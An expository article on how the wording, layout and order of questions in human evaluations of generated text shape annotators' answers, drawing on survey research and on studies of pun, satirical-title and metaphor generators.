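# Writing concrete questions for the human evaluation of generated text

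## What a rating question leaves open

In human evaluation of generated text, people read machine-written language and answer questions about it. Researchers in natural language generation (NLG), who build systems that write summaries, stories, replies and jokes, generally treat it as their most trustworthy test. Software can also score text, often by comparing it with a text that a person wrote. But van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* that such scores are hard to interpret and repeatedly fail to match human judgements. More recently, researchers have begun to use language models as judges. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 recent papers on systems that write longer texts and found model judges in half of them. Researchers now also use human ratings to check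 whether the model judges are any good.

To evaluate generated text, researchers sample a system's outputs, recruit annotators to read them, and choose a criterion, the quality they want to measure, such as fluency or funniness. Then they write a question about that criterion, attach an answer scale and average the answers. In the papers that Mei and colleagues read, the most common scale was yes or no (26%), followed closely by choices between two texts, graded scales such as 1 to 5, and other numeric scores. Among papers that gave the numbers, the medians were three annotators and 170 texts. If all three annotators read every text, the average combines 510 answers.

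Van der Lee and colleagues call all of this intrinsic evaluation, which measures properties of the text. Extrinsic evaluation measures whether the system achieves its purpose, for example whether people who read a computer-written repair manual can fix the machine. It costs more, and only three of the 89 papers in their 2018 sample attempted it. For most systems, then, the evidence of quality is people's answers to questions, and those answers depend a good deal on how people understood the questions.

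Rating questions often name a criterion and leave annotators to decide what counts towards it. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar (2021), in *Human Evaluation of Creative NLG Systems*, took "fluency" as an example. They asked whether a fluent text has to be grammatical or has to make sense, and whether text in American English strikes Americans as more fluent than text in British English. They then wondered what an average of 3.5 could mean if every annotator had interpreted the word differently. In an invented example, one annotator takes fluency to mean grammar and gives a text 5, while another takes it to mean "close to how I talk" and gives it 2, for an average of 3.5. Two annotators who both had grammar in mind and gave the text 3 and 4 would produce the same average, so nobody could tell from the average whether the annotators had interpreted the word the same way.

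Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, warn that two experiments can both report "Fluency" without having assessed the same thing. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a similar problem with two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models. The tests' developers gave only a general definition of a stereotype, so the crowdworkers had to decide for themselves what counted as one, including whether a factually true generalisation about a group did.

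### The missed steak

Under the heading "Go concrete", Hämäläinen and Alnajjar advised researchers to make evaluation questions as concrete as possible, because people tend to find more in a text than the system put there. Their example is the pun "Becoming a vegetarian is a big missed steak". An evaluator could ask annotators "Is this humorous?" or, more concretely, "Is this humorous because the pun 'missed steak' sounds like 'mistake'?" Someone who laughs for a reason the developers never thought of can answer yes to the first question but should answer no to the second.

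Suppose 100 people read the joke and 60 are amused, 35 by the play on sound and 25 by something else, perhaps the dig at vegetarians or how bad the line is.

| Reaction (invented figures) | Readers | "Is this humorous?" | "...because 'missed steak' sounds like 'mistake'?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amused by the play on sound | 35 | yes | yes |
| Amused by something else | 25 | yes | no |
| Not amused | 40 | no | no |
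| Total answering yes | | 60 | 35 |

The right-hand column assumes that everyone reads the question strictly. Some people probably won't, since a "because" question asks both whether they were amused and why.

Both scores are correct, but they support different claims. The 60 supports the claim that most of these readers found the joke funny. A greeting-card company choosing its stock would want that figure and could ignore the other, since a customer who laughs for an unplanned reason still buys the card. The 35 supports the claim that the generator's method, matching one phrase to another by sound, amused about a third of readers. Researchers who offered the 60 as proof that their sound-matching program works would be crediting the method with 25 laughs that had some other source. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar make the same point about systems that learn from a collection of jokes. They argue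 that such a system will produce jokes without necessarily having any internal representation of humour, and in that case the humour comes from the readers and the training data.

One score can also change without the other. Suppose the developers improve the sound-matching, and in a new test 50 readers laugh at the sound and 10 at something else. The score on the concrete question rises from 35 to 50, but the score on the broad question stays at 60, so developers who asked only the broad question would conclude that their work had achieved nothing.

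Neither score is strong evidence about the generator as a whole, because both come from a single joke. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar raise the possibility that the annotators simply liked the humour that turned up in a small sample. Testing more jokes would take more work, because the concrete question fits only this pun, and a study of 170 puns would need 170 versions of it. Writing them is manageable if the generator records which words it matched, but laborious if it is a neural network that keeps no such record.

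### What a concrete question fixes

A concrete question specifies what to look for, leaving few ways to interpret it. But a question can be concrete in some respects and vague in others, so it helps to separate the things it can specify: the feature, the part of the text, the reason, the standard of comparison and the meaning of each answer.

The feature is the quality being rated, and its name alone seldom defines it precisely. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) describes "grammaticality" at different levels of detail. In the simplest description, the evaluator judges whether the text is grammatical. A fuller one specifies freedom from errors of vocabulary and syntax, regardless of what the text means, so well-formed nonsense should pass. A more detailed one lists kinds of error to look for, including wrong tenses, misspellings and wrong prepositions. Another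 version also defines the scores, so that 5 means an entirely correct text and 4 means one with a few minor errors. Without these definitions, two annotators who notice the same misplaced comma may still give the text different scores.

The missed-steak question is specific about the part of the text, since it points to two words, and reasonably specific about the reason. But it leaves the standard of comparison open. Annotators could judge how funny the pun is against other puns, a professional comedian's material, or what they expect from a computer. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form on which researchers record how they ran an evaluation, requires them to state what type of quality they assessed, which aspect of the output it concerned, and whether annotators judged each text in its own right or against a frame of reference, such as a particular person's writing style.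 The missed-steak question also leaves open what counts as a yes, such as whether a faint smile is enough.

Even the reason is ambiguous. "Missed steak" sounds like "mistake", but the joke also needs the literal meaning, because a vegetarian does miss out on steak. A reader who enjoys how both meanings fit is amused by more than the sound, and it is not clear how that reader should answer. The example works better as an illustration of the advice than as a finished questionnaire item.

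Which of these things are worth fixing depends on what the researchers want to claim. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar put "define the goals" before "go concrete" in their list of advice, reasoning that the criteria follow from the goals. Wallach and colleagues break the same idea into stages adapted from political science. Researchers start with a background concept, the loose set of meanings that a word like "humour" carries. They narrow it to an explicit definition, here perhaps "amusement at one phrase sounding like another". From the definition they build an instrument, which consists of the question, the instructions and the rule for adding up answers. Finally, they use the instrument to collect measurements, such as the 35 yeses. With separate stages, people can discuss whether sound-play is the right thing to measure separately from whether the wording captures it. Researchers who go straight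 from the word "humour" to a 5-point scale mix the two questions, usually without noticing.

### Agreement, reliability and validity

Measurement theory offers two tests of whether a question has worked, reliability and validity. According to *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026), reliability concerns whether a measurement can be repeated, and validity concerns whether it is correct. A bathroom scale that always shows three kilos too many is reliable but not valid.

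Researchers can test reliability by giving the same annotator the same text again some weeks later, though they very rarely do. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers reporting such a check, out of more than 80,000 in the field's main archive. Researchers usually measure inter-annotator agreement instead, which is how closely different people's answers about the same text match.

The obvious measure is the percentage of texts on which two annotators agree, but it flatters them, because two people who answered at random would agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, give the formula as

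κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement to expect by chance. Suppose annotators A and B each read 100 jokes and answer yes or no, with these invented results:

| | B: yes | B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: yes | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| A: no | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 45 + 25 = 70 of the 100 texts, so the observed agreement, Po, is 0.70. Each of them says yes 60% of the time. If their answers were independent, both would say yes on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of texts and both would say no on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so the agreement expected by chance, Pe, is 0.52. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.18 / 0.48 = 0.375, which means the annotators achieved about 38% of the agreement possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

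Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly all the answers are the same. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, describe a case in which 95% of items belong in one category and 5% in the other. Chance alone would produce agreement on 90.5% of items, so two annotators who agree on 90% have done slightly worse than chance, even though 90% looks high. This is one reason to report both raw and chance-corrected agreement, as van der Lee and colleagues recommend.

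Researchers have not agreed on how high kappa should be. Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *Modernizing Ground Truth*, found recommended minimums ranging from 0.4 to 0.8, and they argue that the right level depends on how much interpretation the task requires. They would also rather treat a low kappa as a reason to find out where annotators differ than use kappa as a pass mark. Kappa alone doesn't show why annotators disagree. In Harvey and colleagues' scheme, annotators may have ignored the instructions, the instructions may have been ambiguous, the text may not contain enough information to decide, or the answer may depend on the annotator's own values and tastes. Two people who disagree about the steak joke might have understood "humorous" differently, which clearer wording can fix, or one of them might simply dislike puns.

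High agreement is more misleading, because it looks like success. If A and B both take "Is this humorous?" to mean "Does this make fun of somebody?", they could agree on all 100 jokes, with a mix of yes and no answers and a kappa of 1, and the researchers would have learned nothing about sound-play. Artstein and Poesio point out that two witnesses to the same event can share a prejudice and both be wrong. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), a study of the difficulties students have in maths tutoring, compared the labels of three language model families with a human consensus. It reports that the models agreed with one another more than with the humans and shared systematic errors.

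An example from Thomas and colleagues shows a problem with the advice to make questions concrete. Suppose researchers measure students' engagement by whether they raise their hands. Annotators can agree very well on who raised a hand, but the measurement will miss every student who listened closely and kept quiet. "Did the student raise a hand?" is more reliable than "Was the student engaged?" because it leaves out most of what engagement means. The concrete pun question carries the same risk. It may be a good measure of whether sound-matching amused people, but it would be a poor measure of how funny they found the joke, however consistently they answered.

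Evidence of validity must therefore come from outside the agreement figures. Wallach and colleagues list several kinds, including whether the scores differ from scores for a quality that should be distinct, and whether they match what people already know about the concept. For the steak joke, researchers could show a second group of readers "Becoming a vegetarian is a big mistake", which keeps the dig at vegetarians but removes the pun. If nearly as many readers answered yes to "Is this humorous?" for that version, the broad question would have been measuring something other than the wordplay.

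## What survey research shows about how people read questions

Survey researchers faced this problem long before anyone rated computer-written jokes. A government that wants to know how many of its citizens smoke has to ask them, and they may not mean the same thing by "smoke" as the statisticians do. Since the 1940s, researchers have run experiments on how a question's wording affects the answers, and much of what they learned applies to the question about the missed steak.

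### How people arrive at an answer

The standard account comes from the psychologists Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski, who in *The psychology of survey response* (2000) divided answering into comprehension, retrieval, judgement and response. People work out what the question means, recall relevant information, form a judgement, and fit that judgement to the available answers. Effortmark's *Book review* lists the smaller steps within each stage, such as linking the question's key terms to concepts during comprehension.

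A vague word can cause problems at that linking step. One annotator may connect "humorous" with "made me laugh" and think back to her own reaction, while another connects it with "is recognisably a joke" and looks for a punchline. Vagueness can also cause problems at the response stage, when an annotator has to decide whether a faint smile counts as a yes. Smyth describes another fault at this stage, a mismatch between the question's wording and the answer options. For example, "Is this joke funny?" calls for a yes or a no, so it doesn't fit a scale from 1 to 5.

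Models of how people answer survey questions vary in their number of stages, but according to Schaeffer and Presser, in *The Science of Asking Questions*, most include understanding the question, finding or constructing an answer, and reporting it. Krosnick (2009), in a handbook chapter on questionnaires, describes respondents who get tired, or never cared much, and who think less carefully about what a question means. Survey researchers call this satisficing, or settling for an answer that is good enough. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, finds the staged account still useful but accepts that it neglects motivation and the social side of being questioned. Both seem important for paid annotators who rate many texts in one sitting.

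### Changing a word

Researchers test a question's wording with a split-ballot experiment, in which comparable groups of people answer different versions of the question. In the most famous one, which Rugg published in 1941, 75% of Americans said they would "not allow" speeches against democracy, but only 54% said they would "forbid" them, according to CBS News. The two answers mean the same thing, so the figures should have matched. Schuman and Presser ran their own experiments on the two verbs in the 1970s. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022) report in *Lack of replication or generalization?* that another team has since found the same effect in 36 repeats across ten countries and seven languages.

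Other wording effects are less consistent across countries. In a 1974 telephone survey, Schuman and Presser asked Americans whether a person should be allowed to speak against churches and religion in their town, and 65.8% said yes. When the question mentioned "the freedom to speak", 71.7% did. Silber and colleagues repeated the experiment with 23,370 people in 11 countries. Adding "freedom" raised support in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six countries. They attribute the difference to how much each national culture values freedom. A wording that works well with one group of annotators may therefore affect another group differently.

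None of this proves that anyone misunderstood the questions, because "forbid" may just sound harsher than "not allow". To detect misunderstanding, researchers need questions with correct answers.

### Ordinary words with several meanings

Schober, Conrad and Fricker (2004) had people answer survey questions on behalf of fictional characters. A participant might see a receipt and be asked whether the household had bought furniture. This was easy to answer if the receipt was for an end table, but harder if it was for a floor lamp, because the answer depended on whether a lamp counts as furniture, and participants didn't know the survey's official definition. In these complicated cases, participants answered correctly only 28% of the time when interviewers had to leave the interpretation to them. Accuracy rose to 87% when interviewers could explain terms in their own words, whether or not anyone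 asked. With more restricted kinds of help, such as reading out the official definition on request, accuracy was between 55% and 66%.

Survey participants often failed to notice that they needed help understanding a question. *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys* (Conrad and Schober, 2005) reports that even with the most helpful interviewers, participants asked for an explanation in only 47% of the complicated cases. In a web version, participants clicked for a definition in 83% of complicated cases if the instructions had told them to use the definitions to be sure of understanding correctly, but in only 23% if they merely knew that definitions were available. People have little reason to suspect that a survey uses "furniture" in a special sense. Annotators probably have little reason to suspect this of "fluent" either, so they may not read a definition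 if they have to click a link to see it.

People also misunderstand questions about their own lives. In *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey* (Conrad and Schober, 2000), interviewers asked 227 Americans the same ten questions about housing and purchases twice, a week apart. People changed 11% of their answers in the second interview if the interviewer offered no explanations, and 22% if the interviewer could explain the questions. The purchases they listed after an explanation also fitted the official definitions better, but interviews with explanations took 80% longer. *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?* (West, Conrad and colleagues, 2018) tested whether interviewers who explain questions also nudge people towards particular answers. In a national face-to-face survey, it found better answers with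 little increase in the influence of individual interviewers.

People can interpret a question differently even when it specifies a number, an object and a period. In *When Do Misunderstandings Matter?*, Schober, Suessbrick and Conrad (2018) asked people, "Have you smoked at least 100 cigarettes in your entire life?" When people were given a standard definition after the interview and asked again, 12% changed their answer. According to Conrad and Schober, some had counted marijuana or cigars, while others had left out cigarettes that they had only puffed or hadn't bought themselves. In another test, researchers found poorly defined terms in seven questions based on national health surveys, and the estimates changed significantly once they defined those terms.

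Some misunderstandings don't affect the result. In an earlier analysis of the smoking interviews, people's understanding differed from the designers' in at least one respect 59% of the time, but only 45% of those cases led to an unreliable answer. Someone who wrongly counts cigars will still answer correctly if he has never smoked one. Similarly, researchers who evaluate text can ignore ambiguities that don't arise in their texts. For example, if every text uses American spelling, they don't need to decide whether British spelling counts against fluency.

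The names of criteria are probably harder to define than "cigarette". Smith, a survey researcher at the University of Chicago, found that Americans understood "confidence" in four distinct ways, including as trust and as capability. "Coherence" and "humour" also seem open to several interpretations.

Defining the term helps, but people don't always use the definition. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, describe a check on the 1966 sample census of England and Wales, which found that one householder in six had reported the wrong number of rooms. The checkers thought this was mainly because people already knew how many rooms they had by their own definition and ignored the census's detailed one. Even people who adopt a definition can struggle to apply it. *Everyday Concepts and Classification Errors* traces this to the unclear boundaries of concepts.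 A chair is clearly furniture, for example, but a lamp is doubtful. Similarly, an annotator with a good definition of a pun will still have to decide whether two words that only half rhyme count as one.

### The same words in a different layout

Answers can shift even when the definitions stay the same. For *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues recruited 917 people in the United States to label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. Everyone read a tutorial with the same definitions and could reopen it at any time. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts and collected three annotations of each tweet per layout.

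| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen, tick any that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

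Annotators applied each label least often when both appeared on one screen. Kern and colleagues suspect this layout is the most common because it needs the fewest clicks. When annotators went through all their tweets twice, they found less offensive language if they looked for it on the second pass, perhaps because they were tired. Nobody knows which percentages are right. A researcher who compared one system's score from the first layout with another's from the last could mistake a seven-point difference caused by layout for a difference between the systems.

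Language models are also sensitive to layout, which matters because many researchers now use them as judges. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label the same 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs. The designs varied in the order of the labels, whether tweets came singly or in batches of six, and whether the model also had to state its confidence. When the same model and design were run three times, the labels barely changed, with a median kappa of 0.91. Between designs, the median fell to 0.76. The share of tweets that received a label varied across designs by a standard deviation of about 5.6 percentage points for the models, against roughly 3 for people across Kern and colleagues' five layouts. This comparison is rough because the models and people saw different designs, but it suggests that replacing annotators with a model won't remove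 layout effects, and that a model's consistency on one design is weak evidence about its labels under another.

### What is wrong with the pun question

Krosnick's chapter includes the usual advice to use specific, concrete wording, avoid leading questions and ask about one thing at a time. The question "Is this humorous because the pun 'missed steak' sounds like 'mistake'?" is specific and concrete, but it is leading and asks about two things.

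Survey researchers call a question double-barrelled when it asks about two things and allows only one answer. An example is asking whether a joke about vegetarians is "funny and inoffensive". A yes is fairly clear, but a no could come from someone who didn't find the joke funny or from someone who laughed but thought it was offensive. Developers trying to improve a joke generator would want to know which of the two problems the joke had.

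The question also alerts annotators to a pun they missed. They may then find the joke funnier or less funny, so their answers no longer describe a reaction to the text alone. A few annotators could also answer yes for a sound match so weak that nobody would have noticed it without the question.

The wording of a question can reveal what the researchers hope to find. Schoch, Yang and Ji (2020), in *This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?*, argue that such cues could distort human evaluation. Psychologists call features of a study that reveal its hypothesis "demand characteristics", and participants may then try to confirm that hypothesis. In the paper's example, a researcher's system rewrites sentences in a formal style and happens to end every one with a full stop. The researcher tells annotators that sentences ending in a full stop count as more formal than sentences ending in an exclamation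 mark. The annotators can see what result the researcher expects, and because they are paid, they have some incentive to provide it.

Schoch and colleagues also discuss framing, which is how a researcher asks a question rather than what the researcher asks. "How much more fluent is sentence A versus sentence B?" presupposes that A is more fluent, so they suggest asking how the two compare in fluency. Their last concern is anchoring, people's tendency to judge later items against an initial one. A researcher who illustrates "formal" in the instructions with sentences that resemble the system's own output may unintentionally give that system an advantage.

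Schoch and colleagues made up all of these examples because so few papers report the questions that annotators answered. They do cite an experiment from a neighbouring field, in which Dell and colleagues (2012) found that people who knew which of two computer systems the interviewer had developed were more likely to say they preferred it, even when it was the worse one. That makes a similar effect in text evaluation plausible, but we can't infer its size from this experiment.

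The full-stop example complicates the advice to be concrete, because "sentences that end in a full stop are more formal" is a concrete definition. The researcher based it on how one system tends to behave, when it should have come from an account of what formality is. The wording of the pun question has a similar origin, since it describes what the generator was designed to do. Researchers can reasonably test whether the generator succeeded, but they need to do so without telling annotators the answer first.

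### A repaired version

One way to do this is to split the question up and hold back any mention of wordplay until the end. After reading the joke, annotators would answer:

1. How amusing did you find this text? (not at all / slightly / moderately / very / I didn't understand it)
2. If it amused you, what amused you about it? (in your own words)
3. Did you notice any play on words? If so, which words?

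The question about amusement comes first because a specific question can affect the answer to a general one that follows it. Kalton and Schuman describe two studies, one on abortion and one on driving standards, in which the order of the questions changed answers to the general question but not to the specific one. An annotator who has just looked for a pun is likely to judge the joke as a pun. The option to say one didn't understand the joke also matters. When Schuman and Presser asked about proposed laws that hardly anyone could have heard of, 30% of people gave an opinion, but 10% or fewer did when "no opinion" was among the choices.

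The question about reasons is open-ended because a list of reasons can steer people's answers. Schuman and Presser asked Americans what they most wanted in a job. When people saw a card with five options, 17.2% chose chances for advancement. Without the card, only 1.8% mentioned anything similar, and nearly 60% of answers fit none of the five options. People might likewise tick a box marked "the pun" when they wouldn't have mentioned the pun unprompted. Free answers take longer to sort, so for a large study researchers might prefer to build a list from the free answers to a small one. When Schuman and Presser did this, their improved list still covered only 58% of free answers, although they saw some indirect evidence that a well-made list can classify people more accurately than free answers do.

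Asking annotators to write down the words, such as "missed steak", guards against the tendency to agree. In another of Schuman and Presser's experiments, 59.6% of people agreed that individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions are. If wording made no difference, the same share should have disagreed with the reverse statement, but only 43.2% did. Some people apparently agree with whichever statement they hear.

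Together the answers separate outcomes that the original question runs together:

| Amused? | Named the pun? | Reason given | What the developers learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | the pun | The method worked as planned |
| yes | yes | something else | The pun was recognisable, but the humour came from elsewhere |
| yes | no | something else | The joke worked without the pun |
| no | yes | none | The pun was recognisable, but this reader didn't find it funny |
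| no | no | none | The reader missed the pun, perhaps because the sounds are too far apart |

An annotator who read the original question strictly would answer yes only in the first case. The repaired version is also easier to use on a large scale. Its wording never mentions a particular pun, so the same three questions fit 170 jokes, and researchers can check the words annotators write down against the words the generator matched.

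By the second joke, though, annotators know that a question about wordplay is coming and will start looking for it. Researchers could collect all the amusement ratings before mentioning wordplay, but Kern and colleagues' results suggest that annotators may tire on a second pass through the texts. Researchers could also put the two questions to different people, but then they wouldn't know whether the same reader noticed the pun and laughed. People may also be wrong about why they laughed, and may name the pun because it is the easiest thing to name. Researchers can avoid relying on these explanations by showing a second group of readers the joke with a plain "mistake" in place of the pun.

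### From surveys to judgements of text

Kalton and Schuman distinguish factual questions, which have a true answer that someone could in principle check, from opinion questions, which don't. They also describe questions that mix fact and evaluation, such as whether there is street noise in the neighbourhood. Ratings of text include all three kinds. Whether a sentence contains a misspelling is close to a fact, whether a joke is funny is an opinion, and fluency is somewhere between. The floor-lamp experiments are at the factual end, since the researchers could use an official definition of furniture to count correct answers. There is no comparable standard for "Is this humorous?", so a split-ballot experiment on that question could show that two wordings give different results, but not which wording is better.

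Conrad and Schober report that people's understanding of words varies at least as much for attitude questions as for factual ones, so some apparent differences in attitude may be differences in interpretation. They were less sure that interviewers could explain the terms of an attitude question without influencing the attitude. Later research found that explanations improved comprehension about equally for both kinds of question. Still, explaining "funny" may change what an annotator finds funny, whereas explaining a factual term like "furniture" doesn't change the facts being reported.

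Annotators also work under different conditions from survey respondents. Much survey research deals with forgetting, which hardly affects annotators because they have the text in front of them. A survey respondent usually answers a question once, while an annotator may answer it fifty times. This repetition makes it worthwhile to teach annotators a definition properly, but it also gives them time to get bored and gradually adopt their own definitions.

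Because the percentages from opinion questions depend so much on wording, survey analysts put more trust in comparisons between groups who answered the same question, assuming that any effect of the wording cancels out. Kalton and Schuman consider this assumption often reasonable but not always correct. Researchers who evaluate text usually want a comparison too, such as whether a new system is more fluent than an old one, and if a vague question raises both systems' scores equally, the better one will still score higher. The assumption fails when the systems have different faults. Suppose one system writes grammatical nonsense and the other writes sensible text with grammatical mistakes. Annotators who take "fluent" to mean grammatical will prefer the first, while those who take it to mean easy to follow may well prefer the second.

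## What developers of joke and poem generators found

Hämäläinen and Alnajjar gave their advice to "go concrete" after several years of building programs that wrote jokes and poems and asking people to rate the results. They changed their questions over that time, partly because they couldn't tell what some of the answers meant.

### Satirical film titles

In December 2017 Saudi Arabia announced that it would lift its ban on cinemas, and people on Twitter began inventing Saudi versions of film titles, such as "I Know What You Ate Last Ramadan". *A Master-Apprentice Approach to Automatic Creation of Culturally Satirical Movie Titles* (Alnajjar and Hämäläinen, 2018) describes two programs that do the same. The first, a genetic algorithm, replaced words in well-known titles and kept the best variants, judged by how few words had changed and by whether the new word sounded like the old one, had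 a different meaning and was related to Saudi Arabia. The second was a neural network trained on the algorithm's titles and people's tweets.

They derived their questions from a definition of what the programs should achieve. A good title had to be funny, leave the original recognisable and satirise Saudi Arabia. Because people often confuse satire with sarcasm and irony, they didn't ask about satire directly. Annotators instead rated nine statements on a five-point scale, including these four:

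- The title is humorous
- The original title is recognizable
- The humor in the title relates to Saudi Arabia
- The title is critical towards Saudi Arabia

The other five covered whether the title delivered a pun and whether the joke was familiar, obvious, surprising, and sensible in the context of the original film. On a crowdsourcing site, 48 people who knew Arabic rated 50 titles from each program, with 20 people rating each title.

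Alnajjar and Hämäläinen counted a title as meeting a statement if its average score was above 3, the neutral point. By this measure, annotators could recognise the original in 76% of titles, but they saw at most 45% as related to or critical of Saudi Arabia. Alnajjar and Hämäläinen still concluded that both programs could write humorous titles.

The statement about humour relating to Saudi Arabia is similar to the concrete question about the missed steak, since it concerns the source of the humour. One of the titles that scored well for humour was "The Lord of the Lambs: The Return of the King", which a reader could enjoy without thinking of Saudi Arabia. The humour ratings alone would not have shown that more than half the titles failed to convey their intended subject.

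But annotators also had to find the title funny before they could agree with the statement. Someone who saw no humour in "The Wedding Attack", which scored badly here, could only disagree or choose the middle of the scale. The low figure therefore combines titles that failed as jokes with titles that were funny for another reason. The pass mark was also lenient. If 11 of 20 annotators chose 4 and the other nine chose 2, the average would be 3.1 and the title would pass, although nearly half of them had disagreed.

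### Food puns

The next project generated titles about food instead of Saudi Arabia, such as "Beauty and the Beets". Hämäläinen and Alnajjar (2019), in *Modelling the Socialization of Creative Agents in a Master-Apprentice Setting*, compared a genetic algorithm with four neural networks, which learned from different combinations of the algorithm's titles and titles that people had posted on Instagram. For each of 280 titles, 35 people rated eight statements, giving 78,400 answers in total.

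Most of the averages were close to 3. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar divided the titles into 14 groups, and the average for "The title is humorous" ranged from 2.66 to 3.28, with standard deviations between 1.10 and 1.16. An average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.1 could mean that 40% of answers were 3, 20% each were 2 and 4, and 10% each were 1 and 5. But if half the answers were 2 and half were 4, the average would also be 3 and the standard deviation would be 1.0. We can't tell from these figures whether annotators had no strong opinion or disagreed with one another. The figures also combine differences between people with differences between titles.

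The share of titles with an average above 3 is more informative:

| Source of the titles | Has a pun | Related to food | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm (40 titles) | 92.5% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Network trained on the algorithm's titles (60) | 78.3% | 31.7% | 31.7% |
| Network trained on people's titles (60) | 86.7% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Network trained on both, with the algorithm as filter (60) | 93.3% | 60.0% | 56.7% |
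| Network trained on both, unfiltered (60) | 66.7% | 33.3% | 43.3% |
| All 280 titles (calculated from the rows above) | 82.9% | 45.0% | 51.4% |

In total, annotators judged 232 titles to have a pun and 144 to be humorous, so at least 88 had a pun that didn't amuse the average annotator. That is a good reason to ask about the pun and the amusement separately, although even with both answers you can't tell whether the pun was what amused people.

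The statement about food was the most useful to the developers. Its average scores varied the most between groups, from 2.14 to 3.28, and Hämäläinen and Alnajjar could explain some of the low ones. Their food vocabulary came from a historical thesaurus and included words like "steam" and "spit", which few people would associate with a meal. They could fix that by editing a word list, but they could not tell from a low humour score what to change.

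### Were the questions too abstract?

The ratings also contradicted the developers' own impressions of the titles. They thought the network trained only on people's titles was one of the two worst, but annotators found its titles humorous more often than any other program's. At the time, Hämäläinen and Alnajjar wondered whether their statements measured what they were meant to measure. Two years later, in *The Great Misalignment Problem in Human Evaluation of NLP Methods* (2021), they blamed questions that were "too abstract" and left people room to read more into the titles.

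This explanation works for "humorous", but several of the other statements, such as "The title is related to food" and "The original title is recognizable", were already quite specific. Some of the statements had other faults.

Hämäläinen and Alnajjar's statement "The pun in the title is obvious" was ambiguous. They included it to test originality, reasoning that almost anyone could come up with an obvious pun, but annotators could easily have taken "obvious" to mean easy to spot. Of the 60 titles from the network that used the algorithm as a filter, 90% passed as having an obvious pun and 63% as having a surprising one, so at least 32 passed as both. That makes little sense if "obvious" means unoriginal, but a pun can be both easy to spot and surprising. The tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content could also have contributed.

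Four of the eight statements also applied only if the title contained a pun. One of the networks sometimes returned a title unchanged, including "The Butterfly Effect", which has no obvious pun for people to rate as surprising or not. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar don't mention an option for statements that didn't apply. People may have chosen the middle of the scale instead, which would help explain why the averages for these four statements all fell between 2.82 and 3.30.

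The annotators may also have been right and the developers wrong. Two people who have spent months on a program are not typical judges of its jokes, and Hämäläinen and Alnajjar themselves took the ratings as evidence that people write better food puns than their algorithm. The mismatch was a good reason to investigate the questions, but it doesn't prove that they were flawed.

### Finding meaning in random words

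Tony Veale, a computer scientist at University College Dublin, came up with the idea that people read more into a generated text than the program put there. In *Game of Tropes*, he compared two programs that posted metaphors on Twitter. MetaphorMagnet built its metaphors from a store of common associations, such as that a recipe is detailed and a dream is vague. MetaphorMinute put more or less random words into a fixed pattern, with results like "a cubit is a headboard: stational yet tongue-obsessed".

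Veale paid people to rate 60 tweets each from MetaphorMagnet and MetaphorMinute without telling them that software had written them. They rated 75% of MetaphorMagnet's tweets as medium-high or very high in comprehensibility, but gave the same ratings to 54% of MetaphorMinute's. Veale calls this a placebo effect, in which readers assume that a sentence must mean something because it looks like a metaphor.

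He then tested whether people understood the tweets by removing the two descriptive words from each metaphor and asking people to pick the missing pair from five options. Someone guessing would be right 20% of the time. For 78% of MetaphorMagnet's tweets, more than half the answers were correct. None of MetaphorMinute's tweets reached that level, and for 84% of them no more than a quarter of the answers were correct.

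Veale accepts that this result may seem a foregone conclusion, since the random metaphors had no meaning to recover. But the ratings had not shown that. The second task was harder to pass by accident because people had to use their understanding rather than report it. Asking annotators to write down the words that make up a pun tests their understanding in the same way.

Readers can also find qualities that nobody planned. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar mention a headline generator whose output struck annotators as more offensive, although its developers had never modelled offensiveness. In other cases the quality comes from the material the program started with. Gervás, in *Template-Free Construction of Poems with Thematic Cohesion and Enjambment*, points out that many poem generators fill in templates, and it isn't always clear how many features of the finished poem were already in the template.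 Hämäläinen and Alnajjar also cite him for the view that a feature nobody modelled is a matter of luck, and that the program deserves little credit for it.

This problem also affects their own work. The film titles in which a program changed a word were already famous, and their poem generators started from stanzas by human poets.

### Broad questions about poems

In 2019 Hämäläinen and Alnajjar evaluated Finnish poems in two very different ways. Their first study, *Generating Modern Poetry Automatically in Finnish*, used broad questions from earlier research. They asked 20 native speakers whether each text was a poem, how typical and understandable it was, how good the language was, whether it evoked images and emotions, and how much they liked it. Each of the 20 poems had ten readers.

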